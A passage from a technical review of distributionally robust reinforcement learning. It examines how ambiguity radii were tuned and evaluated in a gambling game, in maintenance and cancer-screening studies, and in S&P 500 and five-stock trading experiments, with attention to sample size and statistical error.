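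The results at the other penalty factors may better show how the agents would compare in deployment. For M = 1 and M = 10, Lu and colleagues report results only for a radius of 0.1. If they chose that radius from the results at M = 5 and tried no others at M = 1 or M = 10, then the lead of 0.040 at M = 10 does not come from tuning at that penalty. It would still depend partly on using the true distribution to choose the radius, because that distribution is the same in all three versions of the game.

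### Two other studies

Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, plot performance over a much wider range of radii, from 0.0001 to 10,000. Their controllers steer a simple simulated system for ten steps under random disturbances. In each of 200 trials, they drew 23 new sequences of disturbances, estimated the covariance from them, designed the controllers and calculated the expected cost under the true distribution.

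At a radius of zero, all the robust controllers are identical to the standard one. As the radius grows, they all do better than it at first, but several then get worse. One of these, which minimises the worst-case cost over a Wasserstein set, ends up worse than the standard controller.

A large radius did not hurt the best method in this test, which matched the best controller possible with full knowledge of the true distribution. As the radius grows, the controller this method produces approaches a classical one that is optimal when disturbances at different times are unrelated, as they were here. The harm from too large a radius therefore depends on how well the most cautious policy performs. In the gambling game, that policy never bets, so it earns nothing.

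Al Taha and Bitar then varied the correlation between disturbances and compared the methods again, giving each robust controller its best radius at every level of correlation. This is a best-case comparison, and they state that nobody could compute the optimal radius in practice because the true distribution is unknown.

In *Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems*, Li, Toumazis and Xiang (2026) studied when heavy smokers should have a CT scan. Their robust policy allows for errors in the probabilities that cancer develops and that it progresses. They tested 14 positive radii on 300 randomly altered versions of the disease model and measured the outcome in quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year of life by the person's health.

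The average rose with the radius, peaked at a radius of 1.70 and then fell slightly. At the peak, the robust policy gained 0.039 quality-adjusted years per woman and 0.049 per man over the standard policy, or about 14 and 18 days. The radius limits the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, which can't exceed 2, so 1.70 is close to the maximum, although Li and colleagues call it moderate. At that radius, the worst case can move up to 85% of the probability, but not to transitions that the disease model rules out.

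They picked the best radius using the same 300 models on which they reported the gain, and they leave calibrating the radius from data to future work. Reusing the models may not have inflated the gain much, since 1.70 was also the best or nearly the best radius they reported at other sizes of alteration, for both sexes.

A bigger problem is that much of the gain already appears when the model is almost right. With the smallest alterations tested, the gain was 0.040 for women and 0.048 for men. As the alterations grew, the gain for women rose to 0.058 at the largest, but the gain for men showed no clear trend. A policy that was optimal for the original model should be almost impossible to beat on models nearly identical to it. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from something other than protection against model error, such as approximations in computing the standard policy. The gambling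 game doesn't have this problem, because its standard agent beats the robust one when the model is correct.

The screening study also shows that choosing a radius can mean choosing between harms. For men, with medium-sized alterations, a radius of 1.70 meant about 12 fewer lung cancer deaths and 5,667 more false positives per 100,000 people, while a radius of 0.10 meant about 9 more deaths and 1,973 fewer false positives. Comparing radii by average life-years implies a weighting between these harms, and someone has to decide whether that weighting is acceptable.

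### Setting the radius from five samples

Some rules choose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with a stated probability. With at least that probability, the true cost then does not exceed the robust agent's worst-case forecast. Ramani (2026) proves this for problems with continuous states in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*. A standard agent's forecast can be much less reliable. Ramani constructs a small problem in which, for every odd number of samples, the true cost exceeds that forecast half the time.

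For the Wasserstein distance in one dimension, and with enough samples, the radius that fails with probability at most η is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(c_1/\eta)}{c_2N}}$$

where N is the number of samples. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the tails of the true distribution, which the user does not know. In the gambling game one can avoid them, because on the interval from 0 to 1 the Wasserstein distance is at most the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The DKW inequality then gives a radius of √(ln(2/η)/(2N)), which is 0.61 for five samples and 95% confidence. This radius is for a set centred on the five samples themselves, not on a fitted Beta distribution, but its size is the problem. Under the true distribution's rules, 0.61 is enough to move all the probability to 0 after a bet up and to 1 after a bet down. An agent with a good reference would never bet.

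Ramani also bounds how far the robust policy can fall short of the best possible one. With the Wasserstein distance, the bound is 2εΔ, where Δ is at least the largest one-step cost divided by (1 − γ)². A larger radius makes the bound more likely to hold but also weaker. If γ is 0.9 and costs lie between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.1 gives a bound of at least 20, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 10. The theory is more useful for adjusting the radius to the amount of data. If 0.1 suits five samples, then 0.05 is a reasonable first guess for twenty, because the radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

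Al Taha and Bitar suggest approximating the best radius by holdout or cross-validation. Holdout means training agents at several radii on some of the data and scoring them on the rest. In the gambling game, this might mean training on three samples and testing on two. The agents need a distribution to play against, so the user would have to fit a second Beta distribution to the two test samples, and its mean would have a standard error of 0.17. An agent trained on three samples also has a worse model than one trained on five, so the chosen radius would tend to be too cautious even if the test were accurate.

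Cross-validation repeats this for different splits and averages the results. There are ten ways to hold out two samples from five, but all ten use the same five numbers. If these are the clustered samples from earlier, the distribution looks narrow in every split, so cross-validation cannot show how much of the true distribution the samples miss.

The bootstrap has the same weakness, and here it is easy to put numbers on it. Suppose the user sets the radius to cover 95% of the refitted distributions. Counting only errors in the mean, and using a normal approximation, this gives the following radii for the two example draws:

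| Draw | Actual error in the mean | Bootstrap radius |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out samples | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| Clustered samples | 0.185 | 0.075 |

The agent with the nearly perfect model gets the large radius, while the one whose model is dangerously inaccurate gets a radius less than half the size of the model's error. Holdout, cross-validation and the bootstrap all estimate the model's reliability from the same five samples, so they tend to give the smallest radius when those samples happen to lie close together.

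### Tuning on separate games

With so few samples, it makes more sense to settle the radius before seeing them. The user of the gambling game knows its rules and can simulate it with many invented true distributions. A deployable version of the experiment could run as follows:

1. Decide which result matters most, such as the mean or the 5% quantile.
2. Write down a range of Beta distributions that seem plausible before any data arrive.
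3. For each tuning game, draw a true distribution from this range, draw five samples from it, and train a robust agent at every candidate radius.
4. Score the agents on that game's true distribution, and choose the radius with the best result over all the tuning games.
5. Fix the radius, then play 100 new games on Beta(1.2, 2) with the standard agent and the chosen robust agent.

Using Beta(1.2, 2) itself for the tuning games would remove the luck in picking the best of several scores, but it would still fit the radius to a distribution the user is not supposed to know. With three candidate radii and 100 tuning games, the procedure adds 300 training runs, which is feasible for such a small game. The chosen radius will depend on the range in the second step, so the experimenter should report that range and try at least one other.

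The same procedure can tune a rule for setting the radius instead of a single value. For example, the radius could grow with the estimated concentration, making an agent more cautious when its reference is suspiciously narrow. The tuning games would show whether this helps, because some will contain clustered samples from wide distributions and others will contain samples from narrow ones.

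## How few initial samples limit the conclusions

Every result for the gambling game so far comes from agents with five initial samples. With a penalty factor of 5, the robust agent led by 0.015 in mean score over the 100 games. Those games used 500 initial samples per agent in total, but each trained agent learned from only five. More games would therefore make the estimate of the lead more precise, but they would give no information about the lead with 20 or 200 initial samples.

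To find out how the lead depends on the amount of data, an experimenter has to vary the number of initial samples. Lu and colleagues did not do this, but a study of a different problem did. (The standard errors, extrapolations and worked examples below are calculations from published figures or from the rules of the game, and do not appear in the papers.)

### When to repair a machine

Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) compared robust and plain policies on a maintenance problem in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A machine has eight operating conditions and two repair states. In each period the agent either orders a repair or does nothing. The worst operating condition costs 20 per period, the two repair states cost 2 and 10, and the other conditions cost nothing. The agent does not know the transition probabilities.

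Its data are a single history of T periods, in which a fixed policy picked between the two actions with equal probability. For each T, Li and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with a new history, and derived three policies from every history:

- The plug-in policy estimates the transition probabilities and is optimal if the estimates are correct. It corresponds to the standard agent.
- A robust policy from earlier work by Shi and Chi takes the worst case separately for each state and action.
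- Li and colleagues' own robust policy uses one ambiguity set for the whole model, so a large error in one place leaves less room for errors elsewhere.

Both robust policies had a radius of 4.5/T, measured in relative entropy. For Li and colleagues' policy, this radius has a simple meaning. If n(s, a) is the number of times action a occurred in state s, the set contains every model Q with

$$\sum_{s,a} n(s,a)\,D\big(\hat Q(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|s,a)\big)\le 4.5$$

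where Q̂ is the estimated model and D is the relative entropy. The left side is the logarithm of how much more probable the observed transitions are under Q̂ than under Q. The policy therefore guards against every model that makes the data at least 1/90 as probable as the best-fitting model does, since e^4.5 is about 90. As the history grows, fewer models pass this test and the policy becomes less cautious.

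Li and colleagues then computed each policy's true long-run reward, but they report only how often each one ranked first. Their own robust policy ranked first most often up to a T of about 400, and the plug-in policy did beyond that. The other robust policy performed about as well as theirs on short histories. They suspect theirs could have done better there, because their algorithm solves the worst-case problem less accurately when the ambiguity set is large.

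A count of wins, like a rank test, ignores the size of each win. If the robust policies' advantage lies in avoiding a few severe failures, as it does in the gambling game, their mean reward could remain higher well past 400 periods. The count also favors the plug-in policy because the two robust policies split wins between them. The plug-in policy could come first in 40 runs out of 100, and each robust policy in 30, even if either robust policy would have beaten it head to head.

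The figure of 400 also does not carry over to the gambling game. The machine agent has to learn a separate distribution for each of 20 combinations of state and action, whereas the gambling agent has to learn only two numbers. Over 400 periods, the machine agent gets an average of about 20 observations of each combination. The experiment does show that the ranking can reverse as data accumulate, even when the radius shrinks.

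### Out-of-sample disappointment

Li and colleagues chose 4.5 to control the out-of-sample disappointment, which is the probability that a policy's true reward is lower than the reward forecast for it:

$$\Pr\big(V_{\text{true}} < \hat V\big)$$

A robust policy's forecast V̂ is its worst-case reward over the ambiguity set. Li and colleagues prove that with a fixed radius ρ, the disappointment falls roughly as e^(−ρT) when T is large. Substituting ρ = 4.5/T gives e^(−4.5), or about 1%, at every sample size.

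That 1% is an approximation, not a guarantee. Their bound for finite histories adds a term of at least 200 ln(T + 1) to the logarithm of the probability. At T = 400 this term is about 1,200, so the 4.5 makes no practical difference and the bound is far above 1.

The standard agent in the gambling game has high disappointment if its score on the reference distribution is the forecast. With a penalty factor of 5, its median score on the reference distribution is 0.075, while its best score in any game on the true distribution is 0.073. The agent therefore earned less than forecast in at least half of the games. The robust agent's disappointment cannot be calculated because Lu and colleagues do not report its worst-case rewards.

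A poor policy can still have low disappointment. For example, an agent that never bets and forecasts a reward of zero has zero disappointment. The measure is useful to someone who has to promise a result in advance, but comparing two agents still requires their true scores.

### Why more data should shrink the benefit

The error in an average of n independent samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many samples halve it. The reward lost through this error usually shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, because near the best policy the loss grows with the square of the change in behaviour. Four times as many samples therefore cut the loss to about a quarter.

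The table applies these rules to the gambling game with a penalty factor of 5. The last column starts from the standard agent's shortfall of 0.041 per step relative to the benchmark policy.

| Initial samples | Standard error of the sample mean | Radius scaled down from 0.1 | Standard agent's lost reward, if it falls as 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
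| 80 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| 320 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the 1/n rule holds only for small errors and the errors at five samples are large. Some of the 0.041 may come from imperfect training, which more data would not fix. But if the rule is approximately right, the standard agent loses only 0.010 per step at 20 samples, so the robust agent's lead could not be much more than 0.010, compared with 0.015 at five samples.

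The loss can shrink even faster when the agent chooses between a few separate options. In the two-door problem with p = 0.6, five observations favour the wrong door 32% of the time, 21 observations do so 17% of the time, and 201 do so only 0.2% of the time. Mistakes are so rare after a few hundred observations that being cautious prevents almost none.

### An impossibility theorem

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved the stronger result that, with enough data, no adjustment for robustness improves on plain optimisation in smooth problems, apart from effects too small to matter. The theorem covers decisions based on the raw data or on a fitted distribution, including one fitted by the method of moments.

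The argument is easiest to follow for a decision that is a single number. Plain optimisation misses the best decision by about Y/√n, where Y is a normally distributed error with mean zero. A radius of λ moves the decision by a further λK, where K is a constant. If h measures how sharply the loss curves around the best decision, the lost reward is approximately

$$\frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{Y}{\sqrt n}+\lambda K\right)^2=\frac{hY^2}{2n}+\frac{h\lambda KY}{\sqrt n}+\frac{h\lambda^2K^2}{2}$$

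Plain optimisation gives a loss of hY²/(2n), and caution adds the other two terms. The middle term is zero on average, because Y is as likely to be positive as negative, but it makes the loss more variable. The last term is never negative, so caution also makes the loss larger on average.

The result depends on how fast the radius λ shrinks. If it shrinks faster than 1/√n, both extra terms become negligible and the robust decision performs like the plain one. If it shrinks more slowly, the last term outweighs the others and the robust decision is worse. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, which is usual for a Wasserstein radius, all three terms remain similar in size and the plain decision second-order stochastically dominates the robust one.

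According to Lam, this is compatible with the well-known fact that pulling an estimate toward zero can improve it, because the improvement is of order 1/n², while the loss is of order 1/n. Suppose we estimate the mean of a distribution whose standard deviation equals its mean, and the loss is the squared error. The best shrinkage multiplies the sample average by n/(n + 1). This reduces the expected loss by a fraction 1/(n + 1), which is 17% with five samples, 5% with 20 and 0.5% with 200. Finding this multiplier requires knowing the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, just as finding the best radius in the gambling game required scores on the true distribution.

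### Why five samples are a different case

The theorem gives little information about the gambling game because the approximation behind it treats overconfidence and excessive caution as equally harmful. The approximation is accurate for small errors. With a penalty factor of 5, betting up has a positive expected reward under the true distribution in states below about 0.19. An agent that wrongly passes at 0.14 gives up 0.12 on average, and one that wrongly bets at 0.24 loses 0.12. For larger errors, overconfidence is more harmful. Wrongly passing in state 0 gives up 0.32, while wrongly betting in state 0.38, the same distance on the other side of the threshold, loses 0.60.

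Five samples often produce errors of this size. The fitted distribution also tends to be too narrow, which encourages betting, so the errors are more often in the direction that loses more reward. The middle term in the formula above would then not average zero, and caution could raise the mean reward by correcting a systematic mistake. The theorem also assumes that each method finds its optimal decision exactly, which a neural network may not do.

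Research on small samples is consistent with this. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Robust Sample Average Approximation*, note that the plain method's strong large-sample guarantees do not typically hold in finite samples. Anderson and Philpott (2019), in *Robust sample average approximation with small sample sizes*, derive conditions under which robust solutions do better than plain ones on the true distribution. The published version, *Improving sample average approximation using distributional robustness*, derives them for unconstrained quadratic problems. These problems are smooth, so Lam's theorem also applies, and any gain must shrink faster than 1/n. The two results can both be correct because Lam's theorem covers large samples and Anderson and Philpott's result covers small ones.

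The best robust method can also change with the sample size. *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024) compared two robust methods on a problem with several decision stages, and both beat the plain method on average. The one based on a distance between distributions had the higher mean and median when the training sample was small, and the other did better when the sample was larger. The paper chose each method's parameters by their performance on the test itself, so these are best-case results.

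Plain optimisation can be hard to beat even with little data. Anderson and Nguyen (2019), in *When can we improve on sample average approximation for stochastic optimization?*, tested four alternatives to it, none of them robust methods, on samples of 10, 20 and 50. In their one-dimensional problems, only a Bayesian approach consistently did better. Its prior helped with the Beta distributions, because it covered parameters from 1 to 7 and all the true values were 2 or 5.

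### The penalty factor

Even at five samples, the winner depends on the cost of a lost bet. The radius is 0.1 throughout, and the standard errors treat the two agents' games as independent:

| Penalty factor | Standard agent | Robust agent | Robust agent's lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.0018 | −0.014 to −0.006 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.0066 | 0.002 to 0.028 |
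| 10 | −0.009 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.0113 | 0.018 to 0.062 |

The results at 1 and 10 do not depend on whether the agents shared their initial samples. Even with a perfect negative correlation between their scores, the differences would be 3.8 and 3.1 standard errors.

When M is 1, the standard agent leads at every quantile that Lu and colleagues report, including the worst game (0.040 against the robust agent's 0.007). Its models are just as inaccurate as in the other versions of the game, but a misjudged bet loses little. When M is 10, the same kind of error loses so much that the standard agent's average is slightly below zero, the score for never betting. That average has a standard error of 0.011, so the true value could easily be a small profit. The robust agent's average of 0.031 is clearly positive.

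A straight line between the leads at penalty factors of 1 and 5 crosses zero at about 2.6. Moving the lead at 5 to either end of its interval shifts the crossing to about 2.1 or 4.3. So for this true distribution and radius, the robust agent probably starts to outperform the standard agent at a penalty factor between 2 and 4.

At M = 1, the standard agent beat a robust agent trained with a radius of 0.1, but this doesn't show that robust training itself is worse. A robust agent with a radius near zero should behave almost like the standard one, so a well-chosen radius would probably bring the two close to a tie.

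The penalty factor M probably also affects how much data it takes for the robust agent's lead to disappear. A larger M penalizes overconfident bets more heavily, so smaller errors are still worth guarding against. With a penalty of 10, the lead might remain at a sample size where it has disappeared with a penalty of 5.

### What the game leaves untested

Lu and colleagues conclude that their method suits environments that punish wrong actions more than they reward right ones. The results support this for one true distribution, Beta(1.2, 2). With a different distribution, the same radius of 0.1 could be far too large. For example, Beta(12, 20) has the same mean of 0.375, but a standard deviation of 0.084 instead of 0.236. The average of five samples would then have a standard error of 0.038, so the radius would be 2.7 times the typical error instead of about equal to it. The robust agent might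 turn down many good bets to guard against errors that almost never happen.

The gambling game also leaves out misspecification. Enough samples would eliminate all the agents' errors, which favours the standard agent as data accumulate. Ramani considers a robust policy that uses samples from one distribution but operates under another, and bounds the resulting loss by the sum of two terms. The first is statistical and typically vanishes as the samples increase. The second comes from the mismatch between the distributions and remains however much data there is, but it is always zero in the gambling game.

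Finally, five was the only sample size tested, so we can't tell whether it is typical of small samples or an extreme case. The robust agent's lead could be nearly as large at ten samples, or it could already be gone. A practitioner with 30 observations can't tell from these results whether the robust agent would still do better.

### A fuller study

Anderson and Nguyen's experiment is a good template. They tested every combination of five true distributions, ten cost functions and three sample sizes, and repeated each of the 150 combinations 1,000 times. They also recommend testing competing methods on the same large sample from the true distribution, so that luck in the test largely cancels out. Each of their decisions was a single number that a computer finds quickly. Training an agent takes much longer, so a version for the gambling game has to use fewer runs.

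An experiment could use 5, 20, 80 and 320 initial samples, since each fourfold increase halves the error, and penalty factors of 1, 5 and 10. Each game would draw its own true distribution, for example with a mean between 0.2 and 0.8 and a concentration between 2 and 40. Some distributions offer better bets than others, so the experimenter should measure how far each agent falls short of the best policy for that distribution, as well as its raw score. Within a game, each larger set of samples could include the smaller ones, so that differences in results between sample sizes would depend less on which samples happened to be drawn.

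The study also needs an arm in which the agents' model is wrong. A simple way to create one is to make each bet shift the true parameters twice as far as the agents believe. A bet up in state 0.1 would then lead to an average of 0.26, but an agent that knew the initial distribution exactly would expect 0.32. More initial samples could not correct this belief, because they contain no information about what happens after a bet.

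Four agents would cover the main possibilities: a standard agent, a robust agent with a fixed radius of 0.1, a robust agent whose radius shrinks as 1/√n, and an ordinary agent trained on a Bayesian posterior. With 200 games for each combination, this would take 18,000 training runs, counting the two robust agents once at five samples, where they are identical. Lu and colleagues' published results for the game took 900 runs. An experimenter who could not run 18,000 could drop the two middle sample sizes first. The remaining sizes would still show whether the lead disappears, but not the sample size at which it does.

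At the larger sample sizes, the study should aim to show that the difference between the agents is small rather than to prove which is ahead. Suppose randomness in training gives each agent's scores a standard deviation of 0.01 regardless of the data, while the robust agent's lead and the rest of the spread shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of initial samples. Detecting the lead at M = 5 with 80% power would then take about 150 games per agent at five samples, 250 at 20, 1,900 at 80 and 29,000 at 320. But 200 games per agent at 80 samples would still give a 95% interval of about ±0.002 for the difference, narrow enough for a practitioner to conclude that the choice of agent hardly matters.

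The two robust agents should behave differently in the wrong-model arm. At 320 samples the shrinking radius is only 0.013, much less than the error of 0.06 in the example above, so that agent would behave almost like the standard one. The agent with the fixed radius would still be cautious enough to allow for an error of that size. When the model is right, the same caution would lower its reward at every large sample size. The choice between the two radii therefore depends on whether a practitioner expects more data to correct the model.

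## Testing when the true distribution is one recorded history

In the gambling game, Lu and colleagues could repeat the whole experiment because they had specified the true distribution themselves. Their revised paper also contains two stock-market experiments, where the reference distribution is a simulator fitted to past prices and the true distribution is the real market. The market has produced only one price history for each period, so nobody can redraw the years 2021 to 2025 and run the test again. (The standard errors, correlations, averages and worked examples below are calculations from the published tables, and do not appear in the papers.)

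### Trading the S&P 500

The S&P 500 is an index of 500 large US companies. Each trading day, the agent sees the last 60 daily returns, its current position and the time until the next trading day. It chooses a position between −1 and 1, in steps of 0.25. At 1 all its wealth is in the index, at 0 it is all in cash, and a negative position is a bet that the index will fall. Cash earns 2.4% a year, and each trade costs 0.05% of the amount traded. The reward is the log return, the natural logarithm of the factor by which wealth grows. A log return of 0.231 a year means growth of about 26%.

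The simulator from *Generative Model for Financial Time Series Trained with MMD* (Lu and Sester, 2024) is a neural network that generates the next day's return from recent returns and random noise. Training adjusts the network until its simulated price paths are statistically similar to real ones.

Lu and colleagues trained a standard agent and five robust agents in this simulator, using the same five seeds for each. They tested the trained agents on 1,000 new simulated paths and then on the real index from January 2021 to December 2025, several years after the simulator's training data end. They report two measures of risk-adjusted performance, of which the Sharpe ratio is the better known:

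$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\text{average return} - \text{interest rate}}{\text{standard deviation of returns}}$$

Both parts are annual figures. The maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall in wealth from a peak to a later low. All results for the agents are averages over the five seeds.

| Strategy | Log return, simulator | Log return, real index | Sharpe ratio, simulator | Sharpe ratio, real index | Maximum drawdown, real index |
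|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the index | 0.101 | 0.123 | 0.557 | 0.585 | 25.4% |
| Standard agent (DQN) | 0.231 | 0.079 | 1.823 | 0.367 | 17.7% |
| Robust, ε = 0.002, δ = 0.00005 | 0.167 | 0.079 | 1.793 | 0.507 | 11.7% |
| Robust, ε = 0.003, δ = 0.00005 | 0.138 | 0.068 | 1.892 | 0.516 | 10.8% |
| Robust, ε = 0.002, δ = 0.0001 | 0.191 | 0.065 | 2.042 | 0.362 | 15.0% |
| Robust, ε = 0.003, δ = 0.0001 | 0.131 | 0.062 | 1.739 | 0.414 | 11.4% |
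| Robust, ε = 0.003, δ = 0.0003 | 0.154 | 0.067 | 2.035 | 0.444 | 11.8% |

The standard agent earned more than twice the index's return in the simulator and much less than the index in the real market. The first robust agent in the table matched the standard agent's return of 0.079 in the real market, with a quarter less volatility (the standard deviation of returns) and a smaller drawdown.

Part of that improvement comes from holding smaller positions. An investor who put three quarters of their money into the standard agent's strategy and the rest in cash would have had the same volatility as this robust agent and a drawdown of about 13%. Mixing a strategy with cash leaves its Sharpe ratio almost unchanged, so it is a fairer way to compare agents that take different amounts of risk. By that measure, every agent did worse than the index. A portfolio with about 64% in the index and 36% in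 cash would have matched the robust agent's volatility and returned about 9% a year, though with a drawdown of about 16%.

Lu and colleagues attribute the agents' shortfall to the simulator understating the index's return. The index returned 0.101 a year in the simulator and 0.123 in reality, so agents trained in the simulator invested too little. Lu and colleagues point out that robust training cannot correct this kind of error. It makes agents more cautious, so they would invest even less.

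That argument is sound, but it does not explain why the standard agent's return fell by 0.152 a year. A better market should have helped any agent that mostly held the index. The difference of 0.022 is also small compared with the standard error of a five-year average return, which is 0.076 at the index's volatility. The agent's return more likely fell because it had learned to exploit patterns in the simulated returns that are weaker or absent in real ones.

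### Trading five stocks

In the other experiment, the agent divides its money among Ford, Johnson & Johnson, JPMorgan Chase, Coca-Cola and Walmart. It can't hold cash or bet against a stock. DQN can only choose from a short list of actions, so Lu and colleagues switched to TD3, an algorithm in which one network outputs an action and others estimate its value. Their robust agent, RTD3, is a version of TD3 that trains for the worst case.

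They fitted the simulator to prices from January 1991 to June 2021 and tested the agents first on 500 simulated paths and then on real prices from July 2021 to June 2026. For comparison, they tested two portfolios that began with equal amounts invested in all five stocks. One was rebalanced to equal weights every day, and the other was never rebalanced.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, simulator | Sharpe ratio, real prices |
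|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, restored daily | 0.512 | 0.796 |
| Equal weights at the start | 0.558 | 0.725 |
| Standard agent (TD3) | 0.951 | 0.231 |
| Robust, ε = 0.0005, δ = 0.00001 | 1.104 | 0.209 |
| Robust, ε = 0.002, δ = 0.00005 | 1.165 | 0.161 |
| Robust, ε = 0.02, δ = 0.0005 | 0.556 | 0.558 |
| Robust, ε = 0.03, δ = 0.0005 | 0.523 | 0.637 |
| Robust, ε = 0.04, δ = 0.0005 | 0.489 | 0.638 |
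| Robust, ε = 0.04, δ = 0.001 | 0.487 | 0.587 |

The ranking of the robust agents almost reverses between the simulator and real prices. The two with small radii perform best in the simulator but worst on real prices, where even the standard agent beats them. The four with large radii perform no better than a simple portfolio in the simulator. On real prices they do far better than the other agents, but equal weighting outperforms every agent.

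Lu and colleagues plot the holdings of one standard and one robust agent, which suggest a reason for the reversal. The standard agent often put most of its money in a single stock, while the robust agent with ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.0005 always held all five in fairly even proportions. Caution seems to lead toward equal weighting here, rather than toward never betting as in the gambling game, and equal weighting did very well in these five years. If the simulator's patterns had been real, the same caution would have given up about half of the achievable Sharpe ratio.

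We can't be sure that the radius alone caused the reversal, because Lu and colleagues raised δ along with it.

A well-trained standard agent should earn the highest log return in the simulator, but both robust agents with small radii earned more (0.230 and 0.233, against 0.192). Some of the differences on real prices could therefore come from how well each agent was trained. On the S&P 500, the standard agent, DQN, does earn the highest log return in the simulator.

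### The error of a Sharpe ratio

If returns are independent and normally distributed, a Sharpe ratio SR measured over T periods has a standard error, due to Lo and given in *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns* (2019), of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac12 SR^2}{T}}$$

Here SR is the ratio for a single period. An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.507 is only 0.032 per day, so the SR² term hardly matters. Five years have about 1,260 trading days, which gives the daily ratio a standard error of 0.028. Multiplying by √252 gives an annualized standard error of 0.45, or roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years. Measuring returns hourly instead of daily would not reduce this annualized error.

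The index's Sharpe ratio of 0.585 therefore has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 1.5. Even the highest ratio on real prices in either table, 0.796, is less than two standard errors above zero.

The single history is enough to make us fairly confident that the S&P 500 simulator greatly overstated how well the standard agent would do. The agent's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.823 in simulation to 0.367 on the recorded history, a drop of more than three standard errors. The simulated figure adds almost no uncertainty because it averages 1,000 paths.

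Real returns are neither independent nor normal, because turbulent days tend to come together and extreme days are more common than a normal distribution implies. Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, show that the usual test for comparing two Sharpe ratios is not valid for such returns. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derive a formula that allows for both the clustering and the extreme days. The simple formula is still good enough for a rough idea of what five years of returns can show.

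### The error of a difference

Two agents that trade the same stocks on the same days share much of their luck, so the difference between their Sharpe ratios can be more precise than either ratio. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, uses the approximation that the errors of several Sharpe ratios have the same correlations as the strategies' returns. If two strategies' returns have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference over T years is then

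$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{T}}$$

The table applies this to two cases in which a robust agent outperforms the standard agent. On the S&P 500, the robust agent with ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.00005 leads by 0.140. With the five stocks, the best robust agent leads by 0.407.

| Correlation between returns | Standard error over five years | S&P 500 lead, in standard errors | Five-stock lead, in standard errors |
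|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Lu and colleagues do not report the correlations. The S&P 500 lead would be significant at the 5% level only if the correlation were about 0.99, which is implausible for agents that hold such different amounts of the index. The five-stock lead would need a correlation of about 0.89. If the stocks were equally volatile and each pair had a correlation of 0.3, a single stock would have a correlation of only 0.66 with the equal-weighted portfolio. An agent that often puts most of its money in one stock is therefore unlikely to reach 0.89 with an agent that spreads its money.

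A longer test would help, but detecting a true lead of 0.140 with 80% power takes 80 years of returns when the correlation is 0.9. Detecting a lead of 0.407 with the same power takes 19 years when the correlation is 0.8.

### Five seeds on one history

The published ratios are averages over five seeds, which removes some of the noise. But all five agents traded through the same rallies and crashes. If any two of them have returns with correlation r, the standard error of their average Sharpe ratio over T years is

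$$\sqrt{\frac{1+4r}{5T}}$$

With r at 0.8, this is 0.41, compared with 0.45 for a single seed. A thousand seeds would only lower it to 0.40, while five uncorrelated five-year histories would lower it to 0.20. Adding seeds here is like repeating training runs on one draw of samples in the gambling game.

Averaging over seeds can help the comparison between agents more than this, because differences between seeds partly cancel out. Suppose that in the five-stock experiment the correlation is 0.6 between two standard agents, 0.98 between two robust agents, and 0.7 between a standard agent and a robust one. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then 0.23, so the robust agent's lead of 0.407 would be 1.8 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.86. This would be suggestive evidence that the robust agent is better, but the correlations are guesses.

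Additional seeds help show how reliable the training is. Lu and colleagues report only the average over seeds, so readers can't tell whether the five standard agents all did badly or one very bad agent lowered the average.

Changing other details of the experiment doesn't create new histories either. The first version of the paper tested agents under three combinations of transaction costs in training and testing, and the robust agents had higher Sharpe ratios than the standard agent in all three. All three tests used the same S&P 500 record, so a stretch of prices that happened to suit cautious agents could have produced all three results. The two experiments in the revised paper also overlap, because their test periods share four and a half years and all five stocks belong to the index.

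### Choosing the best configuration afterwards

Lu and colleagues tried five robust configurations on the S&P 500 and six on the five stocks. They plot each agent's trading for the seed with the median final wealth, to avoid selecting on the outcome. However, they chose which configuration to plot by its performance on real prices, which is also selecting on the outcome. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list failing to adjust for multiple tests among five common problems in analyses of Sharpe ratios.

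Pav gives a formula for how much such a choice can flatter the winner. If k strategies are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest observed Sharpe ratio exceeds the true one on average by about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\left[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1k\right)+c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{ke}\right)\right]$$

where c is about 0.577 and Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of a standard normal distribution. For five strategies over five years, the excess is 0.53. If every pair of strategies has correlation ρ, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.17. The best robust agent on the S&P 500 leads the standard agent by 0.149, so luck in picking the winner could account for all of it.

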